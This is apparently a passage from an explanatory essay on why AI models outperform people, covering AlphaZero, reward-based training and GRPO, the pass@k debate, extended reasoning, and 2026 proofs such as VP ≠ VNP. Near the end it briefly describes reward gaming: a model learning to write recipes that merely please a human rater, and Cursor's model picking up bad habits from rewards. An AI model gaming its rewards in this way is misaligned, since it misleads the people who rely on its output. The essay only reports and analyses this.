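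His examples also somewhat overstate how well people learn. Many adults still struggle with percentages after ten years of mathematics lessons, and mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as judging quantities and finding one's way. Since the interview, AI systems have solved mathematical problems that defeated professionals, which is hard to reconcile with very poor generalisation in that field. Epoch AI's tests of research work fit his description better, because models that scored very well on benchmarks misinterpreted their own failed experiments.

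### Culture as shared learning

People also share what they learn, through speech, schools, books and institutions. Hinton's comparison of model copies with a teacher talking to a pupil understates how widely people share knowledge, because a million people can read the same book. Each reader still has to learn the material separately, but can skip most of the work of discovering it. A teenager can learn calculus in a year because Newton, Leibniz and generations of textbook writers already solved the hard problems and found examples that teach it well. Some of what looks like efficient learning by one person is therefore the result of other people's work.

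In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans apply a similar idea to AI. They argue that large models are a new way for people to use information that other people have gathered, as writing, print and libraries were before them, and that it is a mistake to think of the models mainly as intelligent agents. They also compare models to markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which loses most of the detail but is still useful. A model condenses a vast body of text in a somewhat similar way.

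If they are right, comparing a model with one person is a bit like comparing an encyclopedia with one person. The encyclopedia contains more facts, but nobody concludes that it is more intelligent than its readers. It would be more informative to compare a person using a model with the same person using a library, or a model with the whole society whose knowledge it condenses. Hinton's claim that models know thousands of times more than any one person would then be true but fairly unsurprising, since a good university library could also be said to hold thousands of times more knowledge than any one person.

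However, a model does more than a library. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the best models now far outscore non-specialists who could consult the whole web. Farrell and colleagues' view explains well where a model's knowledge comes from, but it fits less well when an AI system proves a new theorem. Their view is also largely compatible with Hinton's two causes, because a technology for condensing culture still needs broad data and enough computers to process it.

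### Making up for inefficiency with volume

The best reply to Huszár on Hinton's behalf is that a poor learner with enough experience can know more than a good learner with little. If, as Hinton's figures suggest, a model knows 5,000 times as much as a person after processing 110,000 times as many words, it has gained about 4% as much knowledge per word. By the condition at the start of this section, 25 copies would be enough to make up for that, as long as they all learned different things. This calculation is very rough, since "thousands of times" is a guess and people also learn from what they see and do. But it would have to be wrong by a large factor for thousands of copies not to be enough.

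If this reply is right, the copies matter more than they would if models learned as efficiently as people. A model that needed only 100 million words could train on a single machine, so pooling what copies learn would hardly matter.

Models can make up for learning less from each example only when they have many examples. The web has millions of pages about contract law, and a computer can generate an enormous number of Go games. But if a firm changes its refund policy in a single email, running more copies of a model doesn't give them more emails to learn from. Learning how a particular team works, or what a particular patient tends to leave out, takes many small experiences that each happen once and that nobody writes down.

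Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks most of what an agent needs to know is of this kind. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he argues that the world is vastly more complex than anything stored on the internet, so an agent has to keep learning about the part of the world it is in. But like Hinton, he expects engineers to copy a robot that has learned from its own experience and let the copies keep learning, instead of training each new robot from scratch.

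## Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools as rival explanations

In board games, a program can become better than any person by learning entirely from its own experience. DeepMind showed this in 2017 with AlphaZero, which used no human games. Thousands of chips played games for it and a single network learned from all of them, so it had the shared learning that Hinton describes but not the web-scale data. Language models start from human text, but developers now also train them by trial and reward and let them reason for hours about one question. Hinton's two causes may therefore account for only part of what these models can do.

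### AlphaZero

DeepMind's first champion Go program, AlphaGo, started from databases of human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself (*Learning to Play*, 2026). AlphaZero extended self-play to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It began with the rules of each game and a network with random weights (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

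The network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move, p, and a prediction of the result, v. Before every move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, mostly along moves that the network rates highly. This search produces a better set of move probabilities, π. AlphaZero plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

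l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting results. The second shrinks as the network learns to favour, without searching, the moves that the search found by looking ahead. The third discourages large weights. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
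| Games played in training | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Length of training | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Overtook | Stockfish, after 4 hours | Elmo, after less than 2 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours |
| Final match of 100 games | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo | 60 wins, 40 losses against an early AlphaGo Zero |

These opponents were all programs, but AlphaGo Lee had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and chess programs had been stronger than human champions for years. Superhuman skill therefore does not require broad human data, at least in a narrow domain.

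AlphaZero needed a huge amount of experience. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, and AlphaZero played about 240 times as many in nine hours. It could do this because 5,000 chips played games while 64 others trained the network, in 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each. A single chip would have needed about five years to play that many games.

This supports the half of Hinton's explanation about copies, with two qualifications. First, the copies mostly shared experience, because the chips that played sent records of their games to the chips that trained the network. Any averaging of gradients happened among the 64 training chips. Second, a single machine could presumably have learned the same things in five years. Copies still matter more here than in pretraining, because they produce the data as well as process it, so more copies produce more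 data in the same time.

DeepMind also ran a fairly direct test of the value of human data in 2017. It trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of professional Go players. This network predicted their moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but within a day AlphaGo Zero was playing better. The result fits well with Hinton's remark that copying experts' moves never takes a program far beyond the experts.

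But a board game has exact rules, so a computer can easily play any number of games and determine who won each one. Even when both players move at random, one sometimes wins, which gives a beginner wins to learn from. A language model with random weights would almost never produce a correct answer to learn from. If it chooses uniformly at random from 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular five-token answer is 1 in 10²⁵. Developers therefore pretrain a model on human text before they start rewarding it.

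### Rewards that a program can check

Developers usually train models in mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They collect problems whose solutions a program can check without human grading, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or running the code. Copies of the model write several solutions to each problem, and the program gives each solution a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

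In GRPO, a version introduced by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the training system compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The system then changes one shared set of weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. As in AlphaZero, many copies gather experience for one network.

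DeepSeek published the best-known demonstration in January 2025. It applied this kind of training to a pretrained model without first showing it human examples of reasoning. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. It also began to write longer solutions and go back over its steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such habits arise from the training without anyone programming them.

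The model that scored 15.6% had already been pretrained on broad data with pooled updates. Whether the improvement beyond that score counts as new ability is disputed.

### New ability or more reliable ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether models could already solve the same problems before this training, only less often. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that a model solves with probability p each time,

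pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a pretrained model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten test problems on each attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves seven of them 90% of the time and never solves the other three.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 63% |
| 8 | 57% | 70% |
| 12 | 72% | 70% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 70% |

The trained model does far better than the original when each gets one attempt per problem, but with 12 or more attempts, the original can solve more of the problems. The three problems that the trained model can no longer solve might require an unusual approach that it dropped during training because that approach usually failed.

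Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 of the hardest elementary problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use approaches it already has, while distillation from a stronger model could add new ones.

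If reinforcement learning only concentrates a model on what it could already do, it resembles low-temperature sampling, except that a checker picks which of the model's answers to favour. The checker's choices can lead the model to the right answer even when most people share a misconception. Reinforcement learning can therefore make the model better than most of the people it learned from on questions where imitating them fails.

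A few studies have since disputed the conclusion. Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued in June 2025 that checking only final answers is too lenient, and that trained models stay ahead when the reasoning must also be correct. In *ProRL* (May 2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on varied problems. It then solved some tasks that the original model had failed in every attempt. One of the coding models in Yue and colleagues' study had trained for only 832 steps, so training length may explain part of the disagreement.

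*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It argues that training a model on small tasks it can already solve lets it build long chains of reasoning it couldn't produce before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so the problem will almost always look unsolvable in a test with 128 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. Becoming more reliable at steps it could already do has given the model an ability that is, in practice, new.

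Reinforcement learning still has a limit, because if all eight attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model therefore learns least from the problems that most need a new approach. The paper argues that a curriculum, which generally means working up from easier problems, can move a model past this limit.

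The evidence fits the view that short training mostly makes existing ability more reliable, while longer or better-organised training can extend it. But these experiments used fairly small open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the pretrained versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't run the same comparison on them.

### Time to think, many attempts and tools

A model can also do better with the same weights if it uses more computation when answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, allows an unusually clear comparison because users could turn its extended reasoning on or off. The last column shows its results when it made many attempts in parallel and a separate scoring model chose among them.

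| Test | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning | With many attempts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 23.3% | 61.3% | 80.0% |
| GPQA's hardest subset (graduate science) | 68.0% | 78.2% | 84.8% |

Extended reasoning removed about half of the errors on the mathematics test and a third of those on the science test. The difference may be because some science questions depend on a fact the model never learned and can't work out by thinking longer. Broad data seems to matter more for the science test, and computation for the mathematics test. However, the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of computation and reinforcement learning, because Anthropic had trained the model to use its reasoning time well.

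Repeated attempts help even without a scoring model. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 71.0% to 86.7% when it answered each question 64 times and gave its most common answer. If a program can check the answers, one success among thousands of attempts is enough, so pass@k measures what the system can deliver in practice.

Tools improve scores further. In July 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 38.6% with them. Some of that gain still comes from broad data, since a search tool gives a model access to human text that it didn't memorise. But access to that text can't be the whole explanation, because it did little for the non-specialists who took GPQA.

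Software that does little more than help a model keep track of its work can matter just as much. OpenAI's memory features raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without changing its weights, so neither more training text nor more learning shared across copies can explain the improvement.

Models have become able to handle longer problems as their thinking time has increased. Researchers on OpenAI's mathematical olympiad team told Scientific American that their tests had progressed from problems a good mathematician solves in a second or two to contest problems that take ten minutes, and then to olympiad problems that take 90 minutes.

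Some projects now use far more than that. Anthropic had a team of agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The agents finished in just under two weeks and produced about six billion tokens, which would take a person 57 years to say aloud without a break. They had Andrew Wiles's proof to follow, so this shows how much careful work a model can do with enough computation, but is weak evidence about whether it can have new ideas.

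### The mathematical results of 2026

The new proofs of 2026 are the best evidence on whether imitation limits what models can do, since nobody had solved the problems before. How the models found the proofs matters for explaining why they outperform the average person.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. The question is how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Until then, the best known arrangement, based on a square grid, gave about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for a constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of even the best possible arrangement. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed positive δ, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ could be 0.014.

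OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. It had no special training for mathematics and no software to guide it through possible proofs, and OpenAI tested it on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. The model may still have had reinforcement learning on mathematics, which is a standard part of training general models. An earlier case suggests that one reinforcement learning system can help train models for different tasks. According to The Decoder, a researcher at OpenAI said that the reinforcement learning behind the company's 2025 olympiad model had also helped train an agent and a model for programming contests.

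The unit distance proof used tools from algebraic number theory. Specialists in that field knew the tools well but were surprised that they had anything to do with points in a plane. The result resembles what Abreu and colleagues call combining facts that no one person held, but on a much larger scale. Broad data almost certainly helped, because a model that knew only geometry would have had to reinvent a good deal of number theory.

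The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, released in November, are harder to describe as a combination of known results. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The two look equally simple, but as matrices grow, the determinant stays easy to compute. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent doesn't, and that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications would be enough. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that Anthropic's proof puts the number of operations needed for an n-by-n matrix at no less than

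exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. Any power of n, say nᵃ, equals exp(a × log n), and since (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds a × log n, the permanent needs more operations than any polynomial allows. OpenAI's proof has an exponent of 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is a slightly weaker bound but enough for the conjecture.

The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur said the work went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). Yet Aaronson describes the proofs as a difficult kind of compression followed by diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Neither proof used geometric complexity theory, which mathematicians had developed to attack this problem. A model that simply continued the literature would more likely have used it.

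The two companies released their proofs within about four hours of each other, and Aaronson thinks the techniques look similar. The similarity may just reflect the natural way to solve the problem, but it could also be a sign that the two models learned from much the same text, as when models from different companies make the same mistakes.

Anthropic credited the whole discovery to an internal research version of Claude. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that the model also wrote the 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean, and that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. The companies have explained much more about how they checked their proofs than about how they trained the models.

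OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens for finding solutions to ten problems at roughly $2,000 at the company's public prices, or about $200 each. In October the company released several hundred more results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from one prompt to one agent, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. These averages leave out the problems the model attempted but didn't solve. Still, three hours is very little for problems on which mathematicians had spent years, so brute computation at the time of use can't be the main explanation for most of these results. Teams of instances talking to one another can't be either, because most results came from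 a single agent, so most of the ability must already have been in the weights.

The Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid motion can break down, took more effort. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of agents found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. OpenAI had started work after hearing rumours that someone had solved two famous problems, and even a rumour that a problem is solvable is useful information.

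It is also unclear whether that model was trained on other mathematicians' work on the same problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on it for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had put their drafts into OpenAI's programming tool. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer when he asked whether it had trained on those sessions. If it had, the proof would be weaker evidence that models can go beyond their sources, though this doubt affects only one of hundreds of results.

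Some of the proofs hardly resemble human mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, describes the central construction of OpenAI's proof as "some alien craziness". It uses a new kind of error-correcting code that she thinks no specialist would have considered natural. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without help from AI. This would make sense if training had rewarded the model much more for correct arguments than for clear ones. A model that only imitated mathematicians should write like them and be no better at finding proofs, but this one seems to have been better at finding a proof than at writing like a mathematician.

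Together, these results show that models that start by imitating people can outperform them. They don't show that imitation alone is enough, because the models also had reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and no company has published a comparison that removes one of them.

### Experience or human text

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Rich Sutton expect experience to become the main source of ability. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used most of the high-quality human data that could improve their best models. That data, by definition, doesn't include new theorems and inventions. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

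They also think human judgment can limit a system. If a person rates a cake recipe by reading it, the model learns to write recipes that look good to that person. If the reward instead depends on how the cake tastes, the model could discover a method that the reader would have rejected. Human ways of reasoning may also limit a system. An agent trained to think like people of a few thousand years ago might have explained the world through spirits, and imitating them would never have led it to physics, however much it practiced.

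Silver and Sutton want agents that learn over months or years from the consequences of their actions, with rewards such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam results. These rewards arrive slowly and are easy to misread. Cursor's model learned bad habits even from rewards that arrived within hours. In much of ordinary work, nobody can say what a checker should check. This may be why models in Epoch's tests were strong at programming but weak at judging whether an experiment had worked.

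Pretraining can be seen as the foundation because a model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds, and human text gives it a realistic chance of success. Even AlphaProof started with human proofs. Text also supplies material for new work, such as the number theory in the unit distance proof. Rewards may often be unnecessary for outperforming the average adult, since GPT-3 beat crowd workers on exam questions in 2020 after pretraining alone.

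Both sides could be right about different stages of training. Pretraining can explain the broad knowledge that puts models ahead of the average person in most academic subjects, while reward-based training seems to explain much of the improvement from GPT-3 to a system that solves open problems. Silver and Sutton's claim is mainly about future progress, and AlphaZero proves it only for games with exact rules.

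The table compares how much each of four causes contributed to some of these systems. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from how developers usually train such models.

| System | Broad human data | Pooled updates | Reward-based training | Computation at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017) | None | Saved years; one network learned from games on 5,000 chips | All of its learning | Large; it searched before every move |
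| GPT-3 on exam questions (2020) | Main cause | Made training on so much text practical | None | Very little |
| Chess models trained on weak players (2024) | Many players, but only one subject | Time saved at most | None | Very little; a low temperature was enough |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the AIME (2025) | Supplied the model that scored 15.6% | Used in pretraining and probably afterwards | Raised the score to 71.0%, with longer reasoning | Voting raised it to 86.7% |
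| OpenAI's unit distance model (2026) | Supplied the number theory | Probably used throughout | Probably important; share unpublished | Extended reasoning, without special search software |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Little direct help with unfamiliar games | Probably used throughout | Probably important; share unpublished | Memory features raised the score from 62.7% to 99.9% |
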